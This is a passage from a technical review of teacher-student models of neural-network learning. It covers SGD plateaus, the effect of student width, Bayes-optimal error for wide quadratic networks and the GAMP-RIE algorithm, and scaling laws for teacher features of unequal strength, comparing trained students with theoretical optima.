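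The derivation fails if training reuses examples, because the weights then already depend on the inputs. Coolen and Saad (2000), in *Dynamics of learning with restricted training sets*, show that this reuse makes the inputs to the hidden neurons non-Gaussian when n is proportional to d. The number of equations also grows with the square of the width, so Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, track the distribution of overlaps in wide networks instead of every overlap.

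In these equations, the student neurons specialise over time. At first they all acquire the same overlap with every teacher neuron, and the error stays on a long plateau. Saad and Solla traced this plateau to an unstable fixed point, as Zhou and colleagues recount. Small initial differences between the student neurons grow exponentially until each one aligns with its own teacher neuron. From a random start, the time this takes grows like log d, as in phase retrieval.

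The plateau's length depends on the update rule as well as the data. *Functional optimization of online algorithms in multilayer neural networks* (Vicente and Caticha, 1997) derives the rule that reduces the average error most per example. In simulations, this rule produced far shorter plateaus than ordinary backpropagation.

### How the final error depends on the student's width

Goldt and colleagues used the equations to study students with more hidden neurons than the teacher. Without label noise, these students can eventually learn the teacher perfectly. With label noise and a constant learning rate, some error remains. How this error varies with the student's width depends on the activation function and on which layers SGD trains.

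| What SGD trains | S-shaped activation | ReLU or linear activation |
|---|---|---|
| First layer only, readouts fixed at 1 | error rises with width | error rises with width |
| Both layers | error falls with width | error stays about constant |

For a student with L extra neurons, S-shaped activations, fixed readouts and a small learning rate, the final squared error is

(ηΔ/π)(L + k/√3).

Each extra neuron has no teacher neuron to match, so it only picks up label noise and adds more error than a matched neuron does. With k = 4, four extra neurons multiply the final error by 2.7. Goldt and colleagues found no case in which weight decay helped these wider students. The error grew in the same way when they replaced the Gaussian inputs with images of handwritten digits. With small enough training sets, however, students wider than the teacher had the lowest error.

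When SGD trains both layers, the extra neurons can become useful. In one run with k = 2 and five student neurons, two student neurons matched one teacher neuron and three matched the other. The readout weights in each group added up to the readout weight of the matching teacher neuron, so the student averaged several noisy estimates of each teacher neuron. For k = 1 and a small learning rate, the final error is inversely proportional to the student's width. A single trained network can therefore do some of the averaging that would otherwise require several networks.

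In ReLU students, neurons do not each specialise to a single teacher neuron, which may be why the students' error stays flat. In linear networks, Goldt and colleagues found weights with lower error than those SGD found. SGD would stay at these weights if it reached them, but it did not reach them from small random initial weights. Very wide students with S-shaped activation functions can get stuck on plateaus where their neurons are unevenly divided among the teacher's neurons.

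The remaining error also limits how close a student with a constant learning rate can get to the optimum. By a standard large-sample estimate, the Bayes-optimal squared error with many examples per weight is Δ times the number of weights, divided by n. For a matched student with η = 0.05, this falls below SGD's final error at roughly 110 examples per input dimension, after which more examples keep lowering the optimal error but not SGD's. A smaller η lowers the final error but slows training, so one-pass training needs more examples. In *Two Approaches to Optimal Annealing*, Leen, Schottky and Saad calculate how the learning rate should decay over time and how the best decay depends on the number of hidden neurons.

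### Random ReLU teachers and automatic width selection

*Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Near Optimal?* (Zhu, Jeon and Van Roy, 2022) tested ordinary training tools against a bound for an optimal learner. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2022) had shown that, for a ReLU teacher, an optimal Bayesian learner needs at most on the order of kd/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, to reach an expected error of ε. The error here is the squared error against the noiseless teacher, divided by 2Δ.

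Each teacher had one hidden layer with random Gaussian weights, biases and readout weights. Zhu and colleagues varied d and k over the powers of two from 1 to 128, so some teachers were not narrow. They used label noise with standard deviation 0.1 or 0.2. They trained ReLU students on 80 per cent of the examples with ADAM, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size of each weight, and used an automatic search to find the student width with the lowest error on the other 20 per cent. They doubled n until the test error, averaged over at least 32 trials, fell below the target.

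The number of examples was almost proportional to kd/ε, as in the bound. The lines they drew through the data are

n ≈ 1.79 kd/ε for noise 0.1, and n ≈ 1.11 kd/ε for noise 0.2.

The easier targets did not necessarily require specialisation. For typical teachers with large d, the part of the output beyond constant, linear and quadratic terms has a mean square of about 0.011. With noise 0.1, the target ε = 1 allows a squared error of 0.02, which a student could reach without learning any individual neuron. The target ε = 0.1 allows only 0.002, so meeting it requires more than a quadratic approximation.

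"Near optimal" here describes how the number of examples scales. The bound is an upper limit on what the optimal learner needs, and Zhu and colleagues knew of no tight lower limit for random teachers, so the optimal learner might need fewer examples. The large-sample estimate above is roughly kd/(2ε), which is lower than the two fitted lines by factors of 3.6 and 2.2. Part of the difference comes from doubling n during measurement, which can overstate the required number by up to a factor of two. The scaling was also noticeably worse than 1/ε for very small ε, and slightly worse than linear in k for large d.

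Tuning the student's width reduced the error at noise 0.1. Compared with students of tuned width, the median error was 1.5 times as high for students with the teacher's width and 1.4 times as high for students four times as wide as the teacher. Counting all the widths tried, training at this noise level used each example about 1,900 times, and this number did not grow with n.

Zhu and colleagues contrast their finding with theorems that gradient methods need more than polynomially many examples or steps to learn every one-hidden-layer teacher. Those theorems are about the hardest teachers, whereas the experiment averaged over random ones. The large gap in *The committee machine* is also for random teachers, but that model has sign activations, equal readout weights and k going to infinity after d. Any of these differences might explain why training did so much better in Zhu and colleagues'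 experiment.

Later work has mostly approached the question through theory. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) cites the experiment as evidence that ADAM achieves the optimal learner's rates when the student's width is tuned. Montanari and Wang calculate a threshold for gradient descent when the numbers of hidden directions and student neurons stay fixed as d grows, so their result does not test the scaling with k. In the closest later experiment, by Nwemadji and colleagues, students trained by gradient descent needed 2.3 to 2.5 examples per weight to specialise, compared with 1 at the optimum. Those students had the same width as the teacher, which did worst in the 2022 experiment, so wider students might need fewer examples.

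## Wide networks: few data, and a squared activation

If the teacher's width k grows in proportion to d, with the ratio γ = k/d fixed, the teacher has on the order of d² weights. When the number of examples n is proportional to d, there are far fewer examples than weights, and plain linear regression can already be optimal. When n is proportional to d², a student can learn what the teacher's hidden layer does, and the student's width, penalty and starting weights begin to matter.

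### Few data: a linear fit is optimal

Take α = n/d first. Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2023), in *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, calculated the Bayes-optimal error for teachers with one or more wide hidden layers, random Gaussian weights and odd activation functions such as tanh. They found that it equals the optimal error for a much simpler teacher, a single linear neuron with noisy labels:

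y = √ρ (θ·x) + √r × (Gaussian noise).

Here θ is a random weight vector, scaled so that θ·x has variance 1. The noise in the formula stands for the non-linear part of the original teacher's output, even though that teacher may have no noise.

With one hidden layer, we can see where this noise comes from by splitting the activation function into

g(z) = cz + remainder,

where the constant c makes the remainder uncorrelated with z. As in narrow networks, a number of examples of order d can determine the linear part of the output, but the remainders depend on the individual weight vectors. Cui and colleagues conjecture that a posterior sample has almost no overlap with any of the teacher's neurons when n is of order d, partly because of the late specialisation in *The committee machine*. The learner then cannot predict the sum of the remainders. As a sum over many neurons, it is also nearly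 Gaussian, so it affects the learner just as label noise would.

The perceptron with continuous weights had a similar remainder, which acted as noise for the square loss, but a Bayesian student could use the information in it. In a wide network with so few examples, the Bayesian student cannot use the remainder either.

With one hidden layer and the activation tanh(2z), which Cui and colleagues used in simulations, the linear part accounts for 84 per cent of the output's variance. The optimal error therefore stays above the remaining 16 per cent however large α becomes. At α = 2 it is 28 per cent of the variance.

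For a linear teacher with Gaussian weights and Gaussian noise, least squares with the right penalty gives the posterior mean, as in the one-weight example. That penalty is the ratio of noise to signal, r/ρ, which is about 0.19 for this activation. The loss is convex, so gradient descent finds the minimum and the trained student reaches the Bayes-optimal error.

Kernel regression, which amounts to training the last layer of an infinitely wide random network like the wide student in the rules-and-facts model, also reaches it. The non-linear part of the hidden layer acts like an additional penalty, so the explicit penalty has to be smaller. In one example from Cui and colleagues, the best explicit penalty is negative, about −0.24.

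They tested the theory at d = 500 with teachers that had one or two hidden layers of 700 neurons. Tuned linear and kernel regression matched the Bayes-optimal error, and a network with hidden layers of 1,500 neurons, trained end to end by gradient descent, did no better. For classification, tuned logistic regression came within about 0.0001 of the optimal error rate, and the square loss came within about 0.001. The formula for the optimum relies on the replica method and on conjectures about Gaussian outputs, but direct posterior sampling at d = 1,000 gave matching results.

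In this regime, the Bayesian calculation predicts the error of a trained student exactly, but only because no learner can learn the teacher's hidden layer. Cui and colleagues also trained students on more data, using ADAM and a number of examples of order d². The teachers had 30 inputs and 20 hidden neurons, and the students had 30 hidden neurons. The students' squared error fell to about 0.00001. Kernel regression, which can learn at best a quadratic approximation of the teacher from that much data, had an error about 1,000 times as large, and linear regression did even worse. There was no formula for the optimum at this sample size, so they could not say how many examples an ideal learner would have needed.

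### A squared activation turns learning into matrix recovery

Maillard and colleagues found such a formula for a teacher that squares the input of each hidden neuron. From here on, α is n/d². Without noise, the teacher's output is

y = (1/k) Σ (w_j*·x)²/d = xᵀS*x/d, with S* = (1/k) Σ w_j* w_j*ᵀ,

where the sums run over the k hidden neurons and the weights come from a standard normal distribution. The d-by-d matrix S* contains everything about the teacher that affects its output, and each label is a linear function of its entries with known coefficients. Learning the network therefore means recovering a symmetric matrix from n linear measurements.

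The student's output likewise depends on its weights only through a matrix S of the same form. Rotating the hidden neurons' weight vectors into one another leaves S unchanged, so many sets of weights give the same S. Specialisation, which was central to the results for narrow networks, has no role in this model, because individual neurons cannot be identified even with unlimited data.

Without noise, Maillard and colleagues find that the Bayes-optimal error reaches zero at

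α = γ − γ²/2 for γ up to 1, and α = 1/2 for larger γ.

Counting parameters gives the same answer. The teacher has kd weights, but rotations that mix its k weight vectors do not change the output, and these rotations have k(k − 1)/2 free parameters. That leaves kd − k(k − 1)/2 numbers to determine, or about (γ − γ²/2)d². If k is at least d, S* can be any symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues, so it has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, or about d²/2.

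For γ = 0.5 and d = 200, the teacher has 100 hidden neurons and 20,000 weights. The threshold is 0.375 × 40,000 = 15,000 examples, and the exact parameter count is 15,050. An optimal learner needs three examples for every four weights.

### The optimal error and an algorithm that reaches it

Below the threshold, the formula for the optimum comes from a simpler problem. Suppose that we observe S* with a random symmetric Gaussian matrix added to it, whose off-diagonal entries have variance t/d. Let F(t) be the smallest possible error in estimating S* from this noisy copy, where the error is the sum of squared differences between the entries, divided by d. The Bayes-optimal error E in the noiseless learning problem then satisfies

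E = F(t) and t = E/(2α).

The second equation holds because any error in the estimate of S* makes the predicted labels wrong by random-looking amounts. Combining the αd² labels turns these prediction errors into noise of variance t in the next estimate.

These equations also explain why the parameter count is correct. When t is tiny, an ideal denoiser can remove the noise except in the directions in which S* could move and still have rank k. These make up a fraction 2γ − γ² of all directions, so F(t) ≈ (2γ − γ²)t. The equations require F(t) = 2αt. Just below α = γ − γ²/2, a small positive t satisfies this, and above that value only t = 0 does.

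Maillard and colleagues propose an efficient algorithm called GAMP-RIE, a version of AMP that works on the whole matrix. Each round has three steps.

1. Predict the training labels from the current estimate of S*, as in ordinary AMP.
2. Use the prediction errors to form a matrix R, which behaves like S* plus Gaussian noise of a known variance t.
3. Denoise R by keeping its eigenvectors and changing each eigenvalue λ to λ − 2t h(λ), where h(λ) is the average of 1/(λ − μ) over the other eigenvalues μ of R.

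The second half of the name stands for "rotationally invariant estimator" and refers to the third step. The prior is the same in every direction, so the eigenvectors of R are the best available. Noise spreads the eigenvalues apart, and the correction moves them closer together.

Maillard and colleagues ran the algorithm at γ = 0.5 with d = 100 and d = 200. The average error over eight runs agreed closely with the Bayes-optimal curve, with and without noise. In every case they examined, the algorithm's state evolution had a single fixed point, so they found no statistical-to-computational gap, unlike in single-neuron phase retrieval. *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing* (2025) later proved their formula for the optimal error for every γ except 1, if the labels contain a little noise.

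### Gradient descent from random starts

Maillard and colleagues then trained students as wide as the teacher by ordinary gradient descent on the squared loss, without a penalty. They used γ = 0.5 with d = 100 and d = 200, and drew the starting weights from the same distribution as the teacher's. The problem is not convex at this width, so gradient descent might get stuck.

Without noise, the error of a single run, averaged over 32 training sets, was very close to twice the Bayes-optimal error over the whole range of sample sizes, and both errors reached zero at about the same threshold. Maillard and colleagues also trained 64 students from different starting points on the same data and averaged their matrices S, which is the same as averaging their predictions because the output is linear in S. The averaged predictor had approximately the Bayes-optimal error. If the students were independent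 posterior samples, its error would be 65/64 of the optimum by the formula from the first section, or less than 2 per cent above it. Maillard and colleagues used only two training sets for these averages, too few to detect such a small excess.

Gradient descent thus takes 64 training runs to reach the optimum here. GAMP-RIE takes one run, but it requires the teacher's width and prior. The gradient-descent students also had the right width and the right scale of starting weights.

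With noise, the averaged predictor stayed close to the optimum only when there were few examples. Maillard and colleagues added noise of standard deviation 0.25 to the input of each hidden neuron, which raises the variance of the labels by about 9 per cent. From α ≈ 0.3, or 12,000 examples at d = 200, all starts led to the same function, so averaging no longer helped, and the error stayed above the optimum. As they increased the noise, the starts began to agree at smaller sample sizes, down to α ≈ 0.2. Even a small penalty on the weights made all starts agree, and it increased the error.

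The posterior explains the difference between the two cases. Without noise, it contains only weights that fit every label, and gradient descent also stops at such weights. With noise, typical posterior samples leave some training error. Gradient descent keeps reducing that error and fits part of the noise, because it lacks the random perturbations that Langevin dynamics uses to sample the posterior.

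### Does gradient descent sample the zero-loss solutions?

Maillard and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that gradient descent from random starts samples the posterior when there is no noise. Their two measurements together support this more strongly than the factor of two would alone. If the average over starts has the optimal error, it must be the posterior mean, because no other predictor reaches that error. The runs must then scatter around this mean with the same total variance as posterior samples if a single run has twice the optimal error.

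However, two different distributions can have the same mean and variance. For instance, a fair coin toss with outcomes +1 and −1 has the same mean and variance as a standard normal variable. The experimental results are consistent with gradient descent sampling the posterior, but the experiments do not test other properties of the distribution, such as how errors in different entries of S are correlated.

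The corresponding statement can be proved for linear regression. Suppose the labels are w*·x without noise, each teacher weight is drawn from N(0, 1), and there are fewer examples than weights. The data determine the part of w* in the span of the training inputs and give no information about the rest. Every gradient is a linear combination of training inputs, so gradient descent corrects the student's weights within that span and leaves their component orthogonal to it unchanged. If the starting weights are also drawn from N(0, 1), the trained student is an exact posterior sample. If they have variance v instead, the error of one run is (1 + v) times the optimum. The factor of two therefore comes from setting v = 1, and a student that starts near zero reaches the optimum in a single run.

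Maillard and colleagues give a similar heuristic argument for the quadratic network. They write S as a combination of the matrices x_i x_iᵀ plus a leftover part that the data constrain only weakly, and suggest that averaging over initializations cancels the leftover part. But S must have rank k and no negative eigenvalues in this model, which makes the two parts depend on each other, so the proof for the linear case does not apply.

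*High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* later confirmed that the starting weights matter. In its simulations, which used noiseless labels, no penalty and a student somewhat wider than the teacher (widths 0.7d and 0.5d, with d = 100), the final error depended strongly on the variance of those weights. A posterior depends on the prior and the data but not on where training starts, so gradient descent cannot sample the same posterior for all these variances. The simulations do not refute the conjecture, which concerns students that have the teacher's width and start from the teacher's prior, but they suggest that the factor of two would change with the scale of the starting weights. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) finds a related effect in training on fresh examples, where the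 student converges to the zero-error solution closest to its start. Those solutions all compute the teacher's function, so in that case the start affects the final weights but not the test error.

In simpler models, gradient descent does not sample solutions uniformly. *How abundant are good interpolators?* (2026) compares linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on a smooth loss with classifiers drawn uniformly from all those that fit the training set. The data came from either a mixture of two Gaussian clusters or a logistic model. Gradient descent had a much lower error at every sample size tested, though still above the optimum. The maximum-margin perceptron also had a lower error than a posterior sample. If the conjecture is true, it is probably specific to the quadratic network and its starting distribution.

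### Very wide students with a weight penalty

In practice, nobody knows the teacher's width, and engineers often use networks wider than necessary and penalise the weights. In *The Nuclear Route*, Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025) derived the exact error of such students for the squared activation. The student has at least d hidden neurons and minimises the squared loss plus λ times the sum of its squared weights.

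This sum is proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues of S. Penalising it pushes small eigenvalues to exactly zero, so the trained student computes a function that a narrower network could compute. The loss is convex in S, and for students this wide it has no bad local minima as a function of the weights. So if gradient descent converges to a minimum, it reaches the lowest possible loss, and the theorem gives its test error. Adding neurons beyond d makes no difference once λ is rescaled to match. In simulations with d = 300 and γ = 0.2, gradient descent matched the predicted curve even where the error was very small.

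The gap between these students and the optimum comes from how they treat eigenvalues. According to *High-Dimensional Analysis*, the trained student's matrix behaves as if it were made by adding Gaussian noise to S*, which gives a matrix like R in GAMP-RIE, then subtracting the same constant from every eigenvalue and setting the negative results to zero. GAMP-RIE instead shifts each eigenvalue by its own optimal amount, which requires knowing the distribution of the teacher's eigenvalues.

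The table evaluates the two formulas for the noiseless recovery threshold, with a penalty so small that the student still fits every label.

| Teacher's width ratio γ | Bayes-optimal, n/d² | Very wide student, n/d² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | γ | 3γ | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.180 | 0.256 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.422 | 1.13 |
| 1 or more | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The wide student falls furthest behind the Bayes-optimal learner when the teacher is narrow, because knowing the teacher's width then helps that learner most. In the example with d = 200 and γ = 0.5, the wide student needs about 16,900 examples, while the Bayes-optimal learner needs 15,000. *High-Dimensional Analysis* conjectures from many simulations that the wide student needs about 17,500 without a penalty. The same conjecture gives 15,000 for a student with exactly the teacher's width.

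For narrow teachers, Erba and colleagues also give the whole error curve. Let a = n/(kd) be the number of examples per weight, and scale the error to equal 1 when there are no data. Both the optimal learner and the wide student start to improve at a = 1/2, which is also where learning starts in phase retrieval. Above that, the optimal error is 4a(1 − a) until it reaches zero at a = 1, while the student's error is

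(2a/9)(4 − √(6a − 2))²

until it reaches zero at a = 3. At a = 1, the optimal learner has recovered the teacher, and the wide student still has 89 per cent of its initial error. At a = 2, it has 31 per cent.

If the labels are noisy and the penalty is very small, the student's error also peaks near the largest training set it can fit exactly, much as the error of the unpenalised square loss does in the perceptron. With more data, the student's error and the optimal error both fall as 1/a. For label noise of variance Δ, in the units of Erba and colleagues, the student's error approaches 3Δ/(2a) and the optimal error Δ/(2a). For narrow teachers, gradient descent on a very wide, penalised student thus has the optimal exponent but needs three times as many examples to reach the same small error.

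## Teachers with features of unequal strength: matching exponents, not matching errors

If some of a teacher's hidden neurons affect the output much more than others, a student can learn the strong ones early and the weak ones only with far more data. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, by Minh-Toan Nguyen and Jean Barbier, calculates the Bayes-optimal error for wide teachers of this type and compares it with the error of students trained by ADAM. The teacher has one hidden layer:

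y = v_1 g(w_1*·x) + … + v_k g(w_k*·x) + noise, with v_i proportional to i^(−β).

The k weight vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, and the squares of the readout weights v_i sum to 1. The width k grows in proportion to d, and n is much larger than d. A "feature" is the weight vector of one hidden neuron, and v_i is its strength. In this section, β is the rate at which the strengths fall, not an inverse temperature. With β = 1 and k = 100, the first feature accounts for 61 per cent of the total squared strength, the tenth for 0.6 per cent and the hundredth for 0.006 per cent.

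### When a feature becomes learnable

Nguyen and Barbier look at one feature at a time. Suppose that the learner subtracts from each label its best prediction of what all the other features contribute. In a wide teacher, the squared error of that prediction is almost the same as the Bayes-optimal error ε of the whole network. If this error behaves like Gaussian noise, the learner faces a single-neuron problem with noise of variance Δ + ε. The signal-to-noise ratio of feature i is then

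s_i = (n/d) v_i² / (Δ + ε).

The overlap q between the teacher's feature and the same feature in a posterior sample is the value that maximises

s_i h(q) + q + log(1 − q),

where h(q) is the average product of the outputs of two neurons whose weight vectors have overlap q. The first term rewards weights that explain the labels. The other two terms act as a penalty, because fewer weight vectors have a high overlap with the teacher's.

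The theory requires an activation whose second Hermite coefficient is zero, which means g(z) is uncorrelated with z² − 1. This is true of tanh and all other odd functions, but not of ReLU. We can also ignore the linear part of the activation, because plain regression recovers the linear part of the teacher's output when n is much larger than d. Without the linear and quadratic terms, h(q) starts with a multiple of q³, while the penalty starts with q²/2. The penalty is therefore larger at small overlaps, and q = 0 remains a local maximum however much data there is. When s_i exceeds a threshold s* that depends only on the activation, a second maximum at a larger overlap becomes the higher one, and the overlap jumps to that larger value.

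For the cubic activation (z³ − 3z)/√6, for example, h(q) is q³. The formula gives a threshold of about 1.46, where the overlap jumps from 0 to 0.65. For tanh(2z) the threshold is about 19, mainly because only 16 per cent of the output's variance lies outside the linear part.

All features share the same noise level Δ + ε, so they cross the threshold in order of strength. As n grows, the Bayes-optimal error falls in small steps, one for each feature. Nguyen and Barbier call the number of features above the threshold, k_c, the effective width of the teacher.

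This derivation is heuristic and assumes without proof that the overlaps settle on fixed values and that the leftover prediction errors are Gaussian. The predicted overlaps and errors agree with simulations at d = 200 and k = 100 by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a method that draws posterior samples by simulating moving particles. However, Nguyen and Barbier started HMC with the first k_c features equal to the teacher's and the rest random. The simulations therefore test the overlaps and the error for a given k_c, but not the value of k_c.

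### Why the optimal error scales as k_c·d/n

The error is a sum over features. For a feature well above the threshold, the formula gives h(1) − h(q) ≈ 1/s_i, so its contribution is

v_i²/s_i = (Δ + ε) d/n.

The strength v_i has dropped out. Every learned feature costs about the same, which is the usual price of estimating d weights from n noisy labels. (Just above the threshold the cost is slightly higher, by 7 per cent for the cubic activation.) A feature below the threshold contributes v_i² h(1), which is the variance of its entire non-linear output. Together this gives

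ε ≈ (Δ + ε) k_c d/n + h(1) × (sum of v_i² over the unlearned features).

The weakest learned feature has a squared strength of about s*(Δ + ε)d/n. If β is above 1/2, ε becomes small compared with Δ as the data grow, so the noise level is nearly constant. Since v_i² falls as i^(−2β), k_c must grow as (n/d)^(1/(2β)). The sum over the unlearned features is of the order of k_c times the squared strength at the threshold, which is again k_c d/n. Both parts of the error therefore scale in the same way, and there are two regimes:

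- Up to a sample size of order k^(2β) d, the learner is still acquiring features, and the error falls as n^(1/(2β) − 1).
- Beyond that, k_c equals k, and the error falls as 1/n because more data only refine features that the learner already has.

For β = 1, k_c grows as the square root of n, so quadrupling the data doubles k_c and halves the error. The table lists solutions of the equations for the cubic activation, with noise variance 1 and a teacher that has many more features than the learner can find.

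| Examples per input dimension, n/d | k_c | Error from learned features | Error from unlearned features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 31 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 64 | 0.0066 | 0.0094 | 0.016 |
| 40,000 | 128 | 0.0033 | 0.0047 | 0.008 |

The exponent depends on the labels being noisy and on β being above 1/2. Without label noise, the unlearned features would be the main source of noise, and the same steps would give k_c proportional to n/d and an error exponent of 1 − 2β. For β below 1/2, even the weakest feature is within a constant factor of the average strength, so all features become learnable once n is of order kd.

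### Students trained by ADAM

Nguyen and Barbier trained students on data from a teacher with activation tanh(2x), k = 100, d = 200, β = 1 and noise variance 0.01. They trained both layers with ADAM for 10,000 epochs, rescaling each neuron's weight vector after every epoch to keep its length fixed, and averaged the results over nine runs. Students whose readout weights were fixed at the teacher's values did worse because they were more likely to get stuck in local minima.

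At each sample size, the experiment compared three widths: the teacher's full width of 100, the theory's k_c, and whichever of the widths 10, 20, …, 100 had the lowest test error. With 40,000 examples, or two per teacher weight, a narrower student had a lower error than the full-width one. Solving the Bayesian equations for this case gives a k_c of about 20. The other 80 features act as extra label noise even for an ideal learner, and a student with 100 neurons has many extra neurons that can fit that noise.

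Below a critical width, the error fell with the student's width m roughly as m^(1−2β), so doubling the width roughly halved the error. A student this narrow learns about as many features as it has neurons, and most of its error comes from the features it misses. Above the critical width, the error rose again.

As the training set grew, the errors of students with a width near k_c followed both Bayes-optimal exponents but stayed slightly above the optimum. Full-width students did worse while there were still features to learn, although their error fell more steeply. Their error started higher because they had fitted unlearnable features, and more data partly corrected this. A steep slope is therefore not evidence that a student is close to the optimum.

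At large n, ADAM failed to learn about 5 per cent of the features, all of them among the weakest, and the error fell more slowly than 1/n. According to the equations, all 100 features are learnable from about 650,000 examples. Failing to learn the five weakest adds only about 0.00003 to the error, but that is as much as the entire optimal error at 6 million examples. Nguyen and Barbier cannot tell whether the failure comes from a limit on efficient algorithms or from their training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of epochs.

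They repeated the experiment at β = 1.2, where the predicted exponent while features are being acquired is −7/12 instead of −1/2. With ten times as much data, the error should fall by a factor of 3.8 instead of 3.2. The two values of β are therefore too similar to test the formula over a wide range.

### What happens if training needs a stronger signal

To explain why the exponents match, Nguyen and Barbier conjecture that a student too narrow to overfit learns each feature as the Bayesian learner does, but with a higher threshold. If that threshold is a fixed multiple of s*, the derivation above still works. The student learns fewer features by a constant factor, but the exponents stay the same.

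In the cubic example, a threshold four times as high would halve the number of learned features at every sample size. The error from learned features would halve, the error from unlearned ones would double, and the total would be about 1.4 times the optimum at both 10,000 and 40,000 examples per dimension. The student would also need four times as much data to learn every feature.

Nobody has proved the conjecture for ADAM. Its support comes from the experiment and from AMP, which in single-neuron models behaves like the Bayes-optimal learner but with a higher threshold.

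The exponents would change if training needed more extra signal for weak features than for strong ones. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen to AMP. The teachers in the paper have even activations and a number of features that stays fixed as d grows. The result depends on the noise sensitivity exponent, which is the lowest power of g(z) correlated with z² − 1. If this exponent is 1, AMP learns feature i from on the order of i^(2β) d examples, as the optimal learner does. If it is 2, as for the fourth Hermite polynomial, AMP needs on the order of i^(4β) d examples.

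For β = 1, the tenth feature then takes about 10,000 examples per dimension instead of 100, ignoring constant factors, and AMP's error falls as n^(−1/4). Defilippis and colleagues expect the optimal exponent to remain −1/2. Their theorem does not cover tanh, which is an odd function. But tanh is also uncorrelated with z² − 1, so the exponent could plausibly change in a similar way for efficient algorithms in Nguyen and Barbier's model.

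The gap might also grow with the input dimension d. For the cubic activation, learning one weak feature is equivalent to tensor PCA, the problem of recovering a direction from a noisy three-way array of numbers. Known efficient algorithms for tensor PCA need a stronger signal than an optimal learner does, by a factor that grows with d. If ADAM has the same limitation, this factor could be equal for all features at d = 200, which would leave the exponents in n unchanged. The student's error would still move further from the optimum as d increased. The ADAM experiments all use d = 200, so they cannot test this.

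### The same exponents from other training methods

One-pass SGD is a case in which the exponents match but the errors are very far apart. In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) analyse teachers with orthogonal features of strength i^(−β) and an even activation whose information exponent p is above 2. The number of features can grow with d, but much more slowly. SGD trains both layers together, and the student learns each feature abruptly at a predictable time. With the best learning rate for each n, the error is of the order of

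( n / (d^(p−1) × a power of k) )^(1/(2β) − 1)

until the student's width limits it. The exponent is the Bayes-optimal one, but n is now divided by at least d^(p−1) instead of d. With p = 4 and d = 200, this means that SGD needs at least 40,000 times as much data to reach the same error, apart from constants.

If the learning rate is the same for every n, the error falls as n^(1/β − 2), which is 1/n for β = 1. SGD does not beat the optimum, even though the optimal error falls more slowly, with an exponent of −1/2. The fixed learning rate has to be small enough for the weakest feature that the student should learn, so SGD takes longer than necessary to learn the strong ones.

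*Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025) also finds a power-law error curve for one-pass SGD with a squared activation. With this activation, each feature is a separate phase-retrieval problem, and its strength determines how long the student stays on that feature's plateau. The many sudden drops in error happen at different times and add up to a smooth curve.

For activations that do correlate with z² − 1, Defilippis and colleagues prove that the optimal error in recovering the features has the same two exponents as in Nguyen and Barbier's theory. They also prove that a neural network trained in two stages can reach these exponents. First, a spectral method similar to the one for phase retrieval sets the first layer using half of the data. Penalized least squares then fits the readout weights on the other half. The procedure doesn't require knowing the teacher's activation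 or β.

In simulations of the spectral method with ten features, β = 1 and d = 2,000, the error's exponent changed from the first value to the second near 100 examples per dimension, as the k^(2β) rule predicts. The spectral step resembles the early phase of gradient descent from small weights, but the theorem does not cover ordinary training of the first layer. It also does not establish that the best possible prediction error has the same exponents as the error in recovering the features.

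Adding layers changes the optimal exponent. For two wide hidden layers with similar activations, Nguyen and Barbier calculate that nothing is learnable until n is of order d², and that the error then falls as 1/n whatever the readout weights are. The difficulty of estimating the first layer sets this rate. They checked the predicted error with HMC but did not report results for trained students in this case.

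### Why extra width hurts here but helps in an experiment with ReLU students

Extra width had the opposite effect in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, where Barbier and colleagues trained ReLU students with ADAM. Students wider than the teacher had lower errors, as if each one averaged several posterior samples. Both experiments used d = 200 and a teacher with 100 hidden neurons, but they differed in most other respects.

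| | Extra width hurts | Extra width helps |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Nguyen and Barbier | Barbier and colleagues |
| Teacher's readout weights | proportional to 1/i | all equal |
| Activation | tanh(2x) | ReLU |
| Noise variance | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Examples per teacher weight | 2, among other values | 8 |
| Student widths | 10 to 100 | 100 to 500 |

The results do not contradict each other, because the two ranges of width overlap only at 100. One experiment shows that a student can be too wide even when it is no wider than the teacher, and the other shows that making the student wider than the teacher can help.

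The ReLU and tanh students also learned different things. When all readout weights are equal, no feature stands out, and the ReLU students learned only a quadratic approximation of the teacher in the available training time. A ReLU student of the teacher's width had about twice the error of an average over many such students, so extra neurons could remove up to half of its error by averaging. Tanh has no quadratic part to learn. Barbier and colleagues found that tanh students of the teacher's width, also trained with equal readout weights, had nearly the same error as their average. Extra neurons would therefore reduce the error little by averaging, but they could still fit noise.

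The readout weights probably matter too. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) reports that ADAM does better when they are unequal. With Gaussian readout weights and plenty of data, ADAM's error fell below that of a typical posterior sample that has learned no individual features. Once ADAM can pick out the strong features, a narrow student can use its few neurons on them and leave out features it could not learn anyway.

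The activation cannot explain the whole difference. In the one-pass experiments of Goldt and colleagues on narrow networks, extra neurons with an S-shaped activation lowered the final error when SGD trained both layers. In the model of Ren and colleagues, surplus neurons stay close to zero and do no harm. With one-pass SGD, the student has no fixed training set to overfit, but reusing data is not enough to make extra width harmful, because the ReLU students also reused data.

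Neither ADAM experiment varies the activation, the readout weights and the range of widths separately. Finding out which of them matters would require training both tanh students with more than 100 neurons and ReLU students of all widths on the teacher with unequal features. It is also unclear whether early stopping or a weight penalty would make the full-width tanh students as good as the narrower ones.

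## Image classifiers and other networks with no known teacher

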